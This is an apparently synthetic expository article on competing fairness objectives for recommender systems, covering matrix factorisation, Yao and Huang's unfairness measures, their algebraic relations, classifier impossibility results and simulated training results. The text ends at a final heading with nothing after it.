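# Choosing among competing fairness objectives for recommender systems

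## How recommenders come to treat groups unequally

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a large stock, such as films, songs, job advertisements or university courses. As Rampisela (2025) describes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, the system usually predicts how relevant each item is to a user, sorts the items by that prediction and shows the top of the list. It learns from past behaviour, which may be explicit (a rating of one to five stars) or implicit (a click or purchase that suggests a liking).

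These predictions can be better for some people than for others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than sixty papers on the problem in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*. One finding they report is that women and older people got less accurate film and music recommendations. Much of this can result from the way a recommender learns, without anyone intending it.

### Learning from ratings

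Collaborative filtering predicts a person's taste from other people's ratings. If a user likes item A, and most other people who like A also like B, the system predicts that the user will rate B highly. Matrix factorisation is a standard way of doing this. Newer recommenders often use deep neural networks or large language models, but matrix factorisation is simple enough to show where unequal treatment arises.

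*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes a method that starts from a table of ratings, with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty because each person rates only a small share of the items. The method gives each user and each item a vector, a list of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers called factors. One factor of a film might track how serious it is, and the matching factor for a user would then track how much that user likes serious films. Training finds the factors in the ratings, so nobody chooses them by hand.

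In the notation of Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, an early study of fairness to users, the predicted rating is

$$y_{ij} = p_i^\top q_j + u_i + v_j$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the prediction for user $i$ and item $j$, $p_i$ is the user's vector and $q_j$ is the item's. The product $p_i^\top q_j$ multiplies the two vectors factor by factor and adds the results, so it is large when the user's tastes match the item's qualities. The single numbers $u_i$ and $v_j$ are called "bias terms", but they have nothing to do with prejudice. The term $u_i$ is high for a user who rates everything generously, and $v_j$ is high for an item most people rate well.

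Koren and colleagues give an example in which the overall average is a separate term. The average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less than average. The initial estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The product of the vectors then adjusts this estimate for Joe's particular tastes. If the product were −0.7, the prediction would be 3.2 stars.

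Training looks for the vectors and bias terms that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

$$J = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{(i,j)\in X}(y_{ij}-r_{ij})^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert P\rVert^2+\lVert Q\rVert^2\right)$$

$X$ is the set of user–item pairs with a recorded rating, $|X|$ is its size, and $r_{ij}$ is the rating. The first part of the loss is the average squared error. $P$ and $Q$ hold all the user and item vectors, and $\lVert P\rVert^2$ and $\lVert Q\rVert^2$ are the sums of their squared entries. These sums form the second part, the regularisation, which keeps the vectors small so that the model does not just memorise the few ratings it has; $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the common version that Koren and colleagues describe, the training program goes through the ratings one at a time, compares each with the prediction, and moves the two vectors slightly in the direction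 that reduces the error.

The loss averages the error over only the cells that contain a rating, weighting each equally. A group with few ratings therefore contributes little to the average, and training can leave its errors large without raising the loss much.

### Sincere ratings, unfair predictions

Yao and Huang use the example of a system that recommends courses to students. Women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2010, so most past ratings of computer science courses come from men. Yao and Huang assume that every recorded rating is sincere and identify two ways the predictions can still be unfair.

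Population imbalance means that some kinds of user are rare. Yao and Huang simulate four kinds of student, who are women or men and either enjoy science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) or do not. In the imbalanced version, women who enjoy STEM make up 10% of the students and women who do not make up 40%, while men who enjoy STEM make up 40% and men who do not make up 10%. Students who enjoy STEM like a given STEM course with probability 0.8, and other students like it with probability 0.2. A like counts as +1 and a dislike as −1, so the average true rating of a STEM course is +0.6 among students who enjoy STEM and −0.6 among the others.

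The two kinds of women differ only in their response to STEM courses. If a woman has rated no STEM course, her record resembles that of women in general and doesn't show which kind she is. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then the average over all women, which with these figures is (0.4 × −0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.5 = −0.36. If she does enjoy STEM, this is 0.96 too low on a scale from −1 to +1, and STEM courses will rank lower in her list. For a man who enjoys STEM and has also rated no STEM course, the prediction is +0.36, which is only 0.24 too low. If all four kinds of student were equally common, both predictions would be 0, which is 0.6 too low.

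Over all women, though, the average error in this calculation is zero, because the predictions are 0.24 too high for four in five women and 0.96 too low for the rest. A fairness measure that compared only the average errors of women and men would miss the problem.

Observation bias means that some groups rarely rate some items. If advisers or algorithms seldom point women towards science courses, few women take or rate them. The system then has little evidence for recommending these courses to women, so women's ratings of them remain scarce. Most collaborative-filtering methods nevertheless treat missing ratings as missing at random.

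This second imbalance can do harm without the first. Yao and Huang's simulation includes courses that appeal mostly to men, with average true ratings of +0.6 from men and −0.6 from women. In the biased setting, women rate such a course with probability 0.1 or 0.2, depending on their kind, and men with probability 0.35 or 0.5. Even when all four kinds of student are equally common, men supply about 74% of the ratings, and the average recorded rating is +0.29 instead of the 0 it would be without the bias. A newcomer with no history gets roughly that average as a prediction, through the term $v_j$. The prediction is 0.89 too high for a typical woman and 0.31 too low for a typical man. With unbiased observation, it would be off by 0.6 for both. In the full simulations, each imbalance alone made the predictions less fair by every error-based measure, and the two together were worst.

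Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, proved a more drastic version. They consider a majority and a minority who like entirely different items, and a recommender that fills in the table using as few factors as the recorded ratings allow. If none of the minority's positive ratings for its favourites are recorded, the solution with the fewest factors predicts zero for those items for every user. When the minority is small enough, this can happen with as few as 2 unrecorded ratings in a table of 100. Entirely separate tastes are a strong assumption, and other solutions may exist, but the researchers show that similar failures occur when tastes overlap a little.

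More data would not always help. Fedorova and colleagues also analyse a recommender that has a complete table of ratings but keeps only the strongest patterns in it. When the majority's patterns are all stronger than the minority's, the system learns all of the majority's tastes and none of the minority's over a range of cut-offs. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) describes a related loss for items in principal component analysis, which also compresses a table into its leading patterns. Those patterns hold little information about less popular items, and they tend to single out individual popular items instead of capturing what items have in common. Fedorova and colleagues found a similar problem outside these methods, in a small language model they trained to recommend books from Goodreads data. It mainly offered popular titles to readers who would have preferred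 niche ones.

Besides underrepresentation, *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) also lists deliberate business choices, such as promoting the most profitable items, and real-world injustice recorded in the data. Such injustice casts doubt on the assumption that ratings are sincere. As Yao and Huang concede, a student's rating of a course depends partly on whether the classroom was welcoming, and a model that predicted such ratings perfectly would reproduce the effects of an unwelcoming classroom in its recommendations.

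### Fair to whom, and in what respect

The harms described so far fall on users. Deldjoo and colleagues point out that a music service's recommendations also affect artists, record labels and the platform itself, whose interests may diverge. Wang and colleagues separate fairness to users from fairness to items. They treat fairness to providers (the people or firms behind the items) as fairness to items grouped by provider. In the course example, the providers are the instructors.

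Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, observe that in most domains users do not compete for good recommendations, because a better list for one student does not make another student's list worse. Providers, however, compete for the fixed number of places in each list.

Fairness also depends on whether a measure compares groups or individuals. Group fairness requires comparable treatment of groups, such as women and men. Individual fairness requires similar treatment of similar individuals, but researchers disagree on what counts as similar. Rampisela notes that many measures avoid this problem by taking the spread of outcomes across all individuals, whether or not they are similar. A system can satisfy group fairness and still fail individuals badly, as it failed the one woman in five above.

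Three aims recur in the research. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, 2022) uses equity to mean that recommendations are equally good for different groups of users, so that errors are about the same size for women and men, for example. Independence means that predictions are statistically independent of the user's group. Exposure, the aim for providers, is about how much attention items get. Rampisela describes it as depending on how often an item appears in users' lists and how high up. Some researchers want exposure to be equal across items, while others want it to be proportional to relevance.

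Equity and independence can conflict. In Yao and Huang's imbalanced population, the average true rating of a STEM course is −0.36 among women and +0.36 among men. A perfect predictor achieves equity because it has no error for anyone, but its average predictions for the two groups differ by 0.72, which violates independence. Yao and Huang conclude that independence is suitable only when preferences are unrelated to group membership, and that enforcing it elsewhere may significantly harm recommendation quality. The argument for independence is that past steering may have caused the difference in ratings, and that a system that reproduces the difference will keep offering women stereotyped choices. Ratings alone cannot show which view is right for a given application, so someone has to make that judgement.

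### Scoring accuracy

Researchers also report accuracy in fairness experiments, because a system could treat everyone equally by giving everyone poor recommendations. For predicted ratings, they usually use the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared prediction error on a set of ratings held back from training. RMSE is in the same units as the ratings, and lower is better.

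The usual score for ranked lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each relevant item in the top $k$ places adds $1/\log_2(s+1)$ to the total, where $s$ is its place, so items lower in the list add less. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible ordering gives a perfect list a score of 1. If only one item is relevant to a user, the list scores 1 when that item is in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. Boratto and colleagues use both scores, and measure equity as the difference in score between two groups of users.

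Missing ratings make NDCG less reliable. Rampisela warns that evaluations usually count an item without a rating as irrelevant. If a woman never took a science course she would have loved, recommending it to her counts as an error. Observation bias therefore distorts evaluation as well as training.

### From fairness measure to fairness objective

A fairness measure is a formula that scores how unequally a system treats people or items. The simplest way to make a model fairer by that measure is to add it to the loss. Training then minimises

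$$J + w \cdot U$$

where $J$ is the loss given above, $U$ is the fairness measure (lower is fairer) and $w$ is a weight that the developer chooses. The measure has become a fairness objective. With $w = 0$, training proceeds as before. As $w$ grows, training accepts more prediction error in return for a smaller $U$. Yao and Huang give the two parts equal weight, which amounts to $w = 1$.

*Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) describes a penalty on the difference between groups' average predicted ratings, which serves independence. The independence methods in *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, align both the average and the spread of predicted ratings across groups.

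Training works by small adjustments, so the penalty $U$ has to change smoothly as the predictions change. Yao and Huang use measures with absolute values, which have a sharp corner at zero, and smooth the corner by squaring any difference smaller than 1. Measures of ranking or exposure are harder to smooth because an item's position changes in jumps. Wang and colleagues find that direct penalties mostly target predicted ratings for this reason, and that they often reduce accuracy somewhat. Developers can also rebalance the training data or reorder the finished lists.

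Ekstrand and Pera object in principle to penalising the gap between groups, because it makes users compete when they don't need to. Suppose the average error is 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men. The gap closes if the women's error falls to 0.2 or if the men's rises to 0.4. Only the ordinary loss $J$ makes the first outcome preferable, and a large $w$ reduces its influence. They prefer to find out why one group gets poor recommendations and fix the cause.

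A developer who adds a penalty still has to decide which one to use as $U$. Yao and Huang tried five candidates, all concerned with fairness to users, and found that none was best on every measure.

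## What the formulas imply about five measures of user unfairness

Four of Yao and Huang's five measures (value, absolute, underestimation and overestimation unfairness) compare prediction errors between two groups of users. The fifth, non-parity, compares the predictions themselves. The formulas overlap considerably, and some combinations of scores are impossible whatever model a developer trains.

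### The five formulas

Take one course, $j$, and two groups, women ($g$) and men ($\neg g$). Let $a_j$ be the average prediction for the women who rated the course, minus the average of their ratings. Let $b_j$ be the same difference for men:

$$a_j = E_g[y]_j - E_g[r]_j, \qquad b_j = E_{\neg g}[y]_j - E_{\neg g}[r]_j$$

If $a_j$ is negative, the predictions for women are too low on average. In this notation, the error-based measures that Yao and Huang define over $n$ items are

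$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |a_j - b_j|$$

$$U_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\,|a_j| - |b_j|\,\big|$$

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\max(0,-a_j) - \max(0,-b_j)\big|$$

$$U_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\max(0,a_j) - \max(0,b_j)\big|$$

Value unfairness is large when the system overrates courses for men and underrates the same courses for women. For STEM courses, this means the system recommends them to men who don't want them and fails to recommend them to women who do. Absolute unfairness compares the size of each group's average error, ignoring its sign. Underestimation unfairness counts only average errors below zero. Yao and Huang suggest it for settings where a missing recommendation does more harm than an unnecessary one, as when a top student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation unfairness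 counts only average errors above zero, and suits settings where users need a lot of time to evaluate each recommendation.

Non-parity has a simpler formula:

$$U_{\text{par}} = |E_g[y] - E_{\neg g}[y]|$$

It contains no true ratings and no item index, because each average runs over all the predictions for a group.

Yao and Huang (2017) credit Calders and colleagues with an earlier requirement for linear regression, that a model's average error be equal across groups. Value unfairness, a measure for recommender systems, applies that requirement to each item separately. The attribution appears in Yao and Huang's workshop paper, *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*.

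These averages weight every item equally, however few people rated it, which makes the scores sensitive to noise. Suppose each rating is a person's true preference plus normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of one star. For a film that one woman and one man rated, value unfairness then averages about 1.1 stars, even if the system predicts both preferences perfectly. With 100 raters in each group, it averages about 0.11. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same ratings.

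### Two quantities behind four measures

Four pairs of average errors on a single item show how the error-based measures differ:

| Women's average error ($a$) | Men's average error ($b$) | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +2 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the predictions are half a point too low for both groups, and every measure is zero because there is no gap between the groups. In every row, value unfairness is the sum of overestimation and underestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness is the size of their difference. Elementary algebra shows that both relations always hold.

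Split each error into a part above zero and a part below zero: $a^+ = \max(0,a)$ and $a^- = \max(0,-a)$. At least one of these parts is zero, so $a = a^+ - a^-$ and $|a| = a^+ + a^-$. The same goes for $b$. Now write $O = a^+ - b^+$ for the gap in overestimation and $D = a^- - b^-$ for the gap in underestimation. Then

$$a - b = O - D, \qquad |a| - |b| = O + D$$

On this item, value unfairness is $|O - D|$, absolute unfairness is $|O + D|$, overestimation unfairness is $|O|$ and underestimation unfairness is $|D|$.

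Suppose that $a$ is at least as large as $b$; if it isn't, swap the groups. Then $a^+ \ge b^+$, so $O$ is zero or positive, and $a^- \le b^-$, so $D$ is zero or negative. Subtracting $D$ from $O$ therefore adds their sizes, and adding $D$ to $O$ takes one size from the other:

$$|O - D| = |O| + |D|, \qquad |O + D| = \big|\,|O| - |D|\,\big|$$

The sum survives averaging over items, so $U_{\text{val}} = U_{\text{over}} + U_{\text{under}}$ exactly. The relation for absolute unfairness becomes a range, because overestimation may dominate on some items and underestimation on others:

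$$|U_{\text{over}} - U_{\text{under}}| \;\le\; U_{\text{abs}} \;\le\; U_{\text{val}}$$

*A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (Farnadi, Kouki and colleagues, 2018) reports results that match the identity. It compares eight models, three of them Yao and Huang's, on about 443,000 film ratings. For every model, overestimation and underestimation unfairness add up to value unfairness to within 0.001, a difference that rounding can explain. For plain matrix factorisation, 0.256 + 0.139 = 0.395. The paper also introduces a "balance" measure, the average of overestimation and underestimation unfairness. By the identity, this is half of value unfairness, so it adds no information.

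Yao and Huang's own film results fit the formulas less well. For the model without a fairness penalty, they report 0.107 for underestimation and 0.153 for overestimation. These should add up to value unfairness, but their sum is 0.260 and the reported value unfairness is 0.234. Averaging over repeated trials cannot produce this difference, so at least one of the figures must have been calculated slightly differently from the printed formulas.

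If value unfairness is zero, the groups' average errors are equal on every item, so the other three error-based measures are also zero. An objective that adds overestimation and underestimation unfairness is the same as the value objective, except for the smoothing that Yao and Huang apply in training. Lowering value unfairness therefore lowers the sum of the two, but one can still rise if the other falls by more.

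Absolute unfairness is a weaker target because it is zero both when the groups' errors are equal and when they are equal and opposite, as in the top row of the table. Suppose the average error on a course is −0.6 for women and +0.2 for men. If training moves the errors to −0.4 and +0.4, the system still underrates the course for women and overrates it for men, but absolute unfairness falls from 0.4 to 0. Value unfairness stays at 0.8, and overestimation unfairness doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

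Yao and Huang give an example meant to show the opposite case, high absolute unfairness with low value unfairness. Predictions for women are off by 2 points "in either direction", while predictions for men are within 1 point of their true preferences. The opposite case is impossible under the formulas, because absolute unfairness never exceeds value unfairness. If errors of +2 and −2 are equally common among the women who rated a course, they average to zero, and both measures equal the size of the men's average error. If all the women's errors are +2 on one course and −2 on another, value unfairness is at least 1 on each course. The example would work only with a measure that took the absolute value of each user's error before averaging.

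Farnadi and colleagues make a different mistake when they say that overestimation unfairness rises whenever underestimation unfairness falls, and vice versa. This is true only while value unfairness stays constant. If the two groups' errors on an item go from −0.5 and +0.5 to −1 and +1, both measures double.

### Equal predictions or equal errors

Non-parity stands apart from the other measures because it ignores what users actually like. To see the conflict, rearrange the difference between the two groups' errors on one item:

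$$a_j - b_j = \big(E_g[y]_j - E_{\neg g}[y]_j\big) - \big(E_g[r]_j - E_{\neg g}[r]_j\big)$$

The first bracket is the gap in predictions between the two groups, and the second is the gap in ratings. Value unfairness on the item is the absolute difference between the two gaps. If the system gives both groups the same average prediction, the first bracket is zero and value unfairness equals the size of the gap in ratings.

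Yao and Huang's film data come from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings from one to five stars. In it, women give musicals 3.79 stars on average and men give them 3.58. If we treat musicals as a single item, any system that predicts the same average for women and men has a value unfairness of 0.21, whatever that average is. Predicting 3.79 for everyone is 0.21 too high for men, and predicting 3.58 is 0.21 too low for women. Predicting 3.685, the midpoint, is on average 0.105 too low for women and 0.105 too high for men, so absolute unfairness is zero while value unfairness is still 0.21.

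For every 0.01 star by which a developer narrows the predicted gap below the true gap, value unfairness rises by 0.01.

Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved a related limit on accuracy. If predictions are independent of group, the two groups' mean absolute errors (the average sizes of their individual errors) add up to at least the gap between the groups' true averages. For musicals, the sum would have to be at least 0.21. The plain matrix factorisation model that Farnadi and colleagues tested had a mean absolute error of 0.76 across all users, which suggests a sum of about 1.5, so the theorem gives little reason to expect parity to reduce accuracy much on musicals. The limit is more restrictive for the simulated STEM courses described earlier, where the gap is 0.72.

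The argument so far concerns parity on each item, which non-parity does not measure. In their survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2023) distinguish global parity, which compares overall averages, from item-level parity, which averages the sizes of the gaps between the groups' average predictions on each item. Suppose that a system predicts 4 stars for nursing jobs and 2 for engineering jobs for every woman, and the reverse for every man. If each group rates the two kinds of job equally often, both groups have an average prediction of 3, so non-parity is zero even though the item-level gap is 2.

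Non-parity can also be high when the system treats both groups the same. Suppose everyone gives one film 4 stars and another 2, and the system predicts these ratings perfectly. If three quarters of women's ratings are for the better film and three quarters of men's are for the worse one, the average prediction is 3.5 stars for women and 2.5 for men. Non-parity is then one star, although both groups get the same prediction for each film.

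The case for parity is that recorded ratings may be a product of discrimination. Farnadi and colleagues give the example of job data with a lot of evidence that nursing is a successful career for women. They point out that a woman does not need nursing recommendations to succeed, but a model trained on such data will tend to offer them.

The strength of this case depends on how much of the gap comes from discrimination. On the simulated STEM courses, the gap is 0.72. If an unwelcoming classroom lowered the women's ratings by $d$, between 0 and 0.72, the gap without discrimination would be $0.72 - d$. A system that reproduces the recorded ratings makes the gap too wide by $d$, and a system with equal predictions makes it too narrow by $0.72 - d$. Equal predictions come closer only if $d$ is above 0.36, so that discrimination accounts for more than half of the gap, and $d$ can't be determined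 from ratings alone.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or regulation may require organisations to take people from different groups in equal proportion. But such rules concern the share of people selected, and equal average predictions do not guarantee equal shares. The nursing example also shows that concern about stereotyped careers supports item-level parity more than the global version that Yao and Huang use.

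### Errors that cancel within a group

All five measures average over each group before comparing the two, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A reviewer of Yao and Huang's paper for the NeurIPS 2017 machine-learning conference objected that a model could therefore have none of the biases they define and still perform terribly for one group and very well for the other. The reviewer thought that measuring accuracy on each rating would be closer to existing fairness criteria.

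Suppose a model's predictions for a course are 2 points too high for half of the women who rated it and 2 points too low for the other half, while every prediction for men is exactly right. Both groups' average errors are zero, so all four error-based measures are zero. Non-parity is also zero if women and men rate the course equally on average.

Vassøy and Langseth describe an alternative that Wu and colleagues used in 2021, which takes the size of each user's error first:

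$$U_{\text{user}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\,E_g\big[|y-r|\big]_j - E_{\neg g}\big[|y-r|\big]_j\,\Big|$$

In the example just given, this measure is 2. But it cannot replace value unfairness, because it ignores the direction of errors. If every prediction is half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men, $U_{\text{user}}$ is zero.

The per-user measure also counts some variation that no system could predict. Suppose that men like a course with probability 0.8 and women with probability 0.5, and that nothing else is known about them. If a like counts as +1 and a dislike as −1, the true average is 0.6 for men and 0 for women. A system that predicts exactly these averages has an average absolute error of 0.64 for men and 1 for women, so $U_{\text{user}}$ is 0.36. Averaging over each group first removes this noise, which is an argument for Yao and Huang's approach when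 each group has many raters.

Even the per-user measure would miss the harm to the one woman in five who would enjoy STEM courses but has rated none. The errors of 0.24 and 0.96 in that example are as common among men as among women, but in the opposite direction, so the average error size is 0.384 in both groups and $U_{\text{user}}$ is zero. To detect the harm, an evaluator has to compare people within a group. Wang and colleagues note that individual fairness can be seen as group fairness with one person in each group. With groups of one, different people's errors cannot cancel out within a group. Vassøy and Langseth list a measure along these lines that averages the squared difference in recommendation quality over all pairs of users.

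*Fair Regression* (2019) proposes limiting each group's average loss instead of penalizing the gap between groups. Individual losses such as squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other out. The method also avoids Ekstrand and Pera's objection to gap penalties, which is that they can make predictions worse for one group merely to match a group that is harder to predict. The developer has to decide what level of error is acceptable.

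Adding more measures of this sort would not guarantee fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria that compare group averages and still violate another criterion of the same kind. The errors of +2 and −2 are a simple case, since the averages match but the spreads differ. Requiring a model to satisfy every such criterion is demanding, because any remaining difference between the groups' data can then count as unfairness, including a difference in taste.

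### What carries over from classifiers

The best-known conflicts between fairness measures concern yes-or-no outcomes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers had already found similar conflicts in educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

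Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two sides had incompatible demands. They consider three conditions on a score between 0 and 1. Calibration within groups means that, in each group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. Balance for the positive class means that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class is the same condition for people who turn out negative. In their online advertising example, which is close to recommendation, a woman who wants to see an advert should get the same score as a man who wants to see it.

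The proof is short. Let $p$ be the share of positives in a group, $s_1$ the average score of positives and $s_0$ the average score of negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so

$$(1-p)\,s_0 + p\,s_1 = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_0 = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - s_1)$$

Chouldechova reports that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended, so $p/(1-p)$ is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. The balance conditions require $s_0$ and $s_1$ to be the same in both groups. When the fractions differ, this is possible only with perfect prediction, where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$. The conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of positives.

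Chouldechova obtained a similar result for high-risk labels:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get the label, FNR is the share of reoffenders who don't, and PPV is the share of labelled people who reoffend. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups, these base rates make the FPR 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

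The conflict between parity and calibration also holds for ratings, because the argument uses only averages. If predictions for musicals are calibrated for women and for men, each group's average prediction equals its average rating, so the average predictions differ by 0.21 and violate parity. Researchers still report parity alongside error-based measures. For example, *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) uses demographic parity together with equal opportunity, which measures whether users with similar interests get equal recommendation opportunities.

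No such impossibility applies among Yao and Huang's four error-based measures, which can all be zero even when the groups' preferences differ and the predictions are poor. On the simulated STEM courses, this happens if a system predicts −0.36 for every woman and +0.36 for every man, because each prediction equals the group's true average. The predictions depend only on gender. They are calibrated within groups, but women who like a course get a prediction 0.72 lower than men who like it, which violates balance for the positive class. Yao and Huang's measures do not detect this kind of stereotyping because they compare whole groups, whereas the classifier criteria compare people with the same true outcome.

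A developer could add a balance condition for ratings, requiring women and men who gave a film the same number of stars to have the same average prediction. Whether this conflicts with calibration depends on the data. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example where the two are compatible. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system's only information is whether an outcome is above 0.5, so it predicts 0.75 or 0.25. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. Calibration and balance both hold, even though the groups' average outcomes are 0.70 and 0.30 and the predictions are imperfect.

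This only appears to contradict *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019), which states that the impossibility extends beyond yes-or-no outcomes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) adds that the general result can fail if some combination of group, outcome and prediction never occurs. In Elzayn and Goldin's example, an outcome below 0.5 never occurs with a prediction of 0.75.

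Real recommenders are unlikely to avoid the impossibility in this way, since almost any star rating can occur with almost any prediction. Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility holds for predictions that are calibrated overall if two conditions are met. One group's share must only rise or only fall as the rating increases, and average predictions must change by no more than the ratings do. The second condition is plausible for matrix factorisation, because regularisation tends to pull predictions towards the average.

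Researchers also disagree about whether balance is worth pursuing. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* rejects its stricter form, separation, as unhelpful because enforcing equality among people with the same outcome can lead to counterproductive procedures, even in simple linear regression. Without separation, however, a system that predicts from gender alone can pass as fair.

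Accuracy is a less reliable guide to unfairness for ratings than for classifiers. Elzayn and Goldin show that, for yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are calibrated overall, a weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance equals the mean squared error times a fixed difference between the groups. A more accurate model therefore has less total unfairness, although unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out within that total. For ratings, the total depends on where on the scale the errors fall and which group is concentrated there, so a more accurate model can have more total unfairness.

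## Training experiments that optimise one fairness measure at a time

Yao and Huang concluded from two experiments, one with simulated course ratings and one with real film ratings, that no objective is best on every measure. In each experiment, they trained one matrix factorisation model with the ordinary loss and five more that each added a different fairness measure to that loss. They then scored all six models on every measure.

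Reducing value unfairness to zero would also reduce the other error-based measures to zero, which suggests that the value objective should do well. But training stops well short of zero, and the formulas don't determine how much unfairness will remain on each measure.

### The simulated courses

Yao and Huang simulated 400 students, of the four kinds described earlier, and 300 courses. Some courses appeal mostly to women, some are STEM courses, and some appeal mostly to men. Each set of three probabilities below follows that order.

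| Kind of student | Share of students | Chance of liking a course | Chance of rating a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 0.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.05 / 0.5 / 0.35 |

If the three groups of courses are the same size, every kind of student rates 30% of all courses, and the model learns from about 36,000 of the 120,000 possible ratings. Women and men then give the same number of ratings, but for different courses.

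The rating probabilities for men look wrong, because men who don't enjoy STEM rate STEM courses more often than men who do. Yao and Huang's workshop paper prints the men's two rows the other way round, which makes more sense. It is unclear which version produced the results.

Each student and each course had a vector of only two factors, and training ran for 250 steps. Yao and Huang then scored the models on the student–course pairs without a recorded rating. They compared each prediction with the true average rating for that kind of student and course, which is always +0.6 or −0.6. Only a simulation allows this, because nobody knows how real users would rate items they never tried. The scores are averages over three generated datasets.

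| Objective | Error | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation | Non-parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.443 | 0.107 | 0.544 | 0.362 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.063 | 0.199 | 0.324 |
| Absolute | 0.205 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0.135 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| Underestimation | 0.269 | 0.512 | 0.401 | 0.060 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Overestimation | 0.130 | 0.296 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
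| Non-parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.124 | 0.573 | 0.251 |

Each row is a trained model and each column is a score. "Error" means the average squared error. Comparing a row with the top row shows what that model's objective changed, and reading down a column shows which objective did best on that measure.

Training with the value objective cut value unfairness by 62%, from 0.649 to 0.245, and gave the lowest overestimation unfairness. Its scores on the other two error-based measures were within the margins of error of the best, at 0.063 against 0.060 for underestimation and 0.177 against 0.172 for absolute unfairness. It also tied for the lowest error. Non-parity was the exception, at 0.324 against 0.251 for the parity objective. The clear conflict is therefore between parity and the other measures, although Yao and Huang's conclusion is literally true of these results.

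Compared with no fairness objective, the parity objective made the error-based scores somewhat worse, raising value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697 and underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.124. Its low non-parity score is also of doubtful value. Women and men in the simulation like different courses, so even perfect predictions for the scored pairs would differ between them by about 0.29 on average, or 0.25 with the workshop paper's probabilities (again assuming equally large groups of courses). The parity objective brought the difference in averages to about that level, but its predictions for individual courses had the highest error in the table.

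Training with the absolute objective lowered overestimation unfairness from 0.544 to 0.400 but raised underestimation unfairness from 0.107 to 0.135, as the algebra suggested it might. Even on absolute unfairness, its score of 0.267 was well above the scores from the value and overestimation objectives. This can happen because training searches step by step and may settle on a solution that is only locally best.

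Overestimation accounted for 84% of the total unfairness before any fairness objective was applied, which explains much of the remaining pattern. The overestimation objective did nearly as well as the value objective, while the underestimation objective could directly reduce only the other 16% and left value unfairness at 0.512. On data where underestimation dominated, the underestimation objective might well do better than the overestimation objective.

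### Did fairness make the model more accurate?

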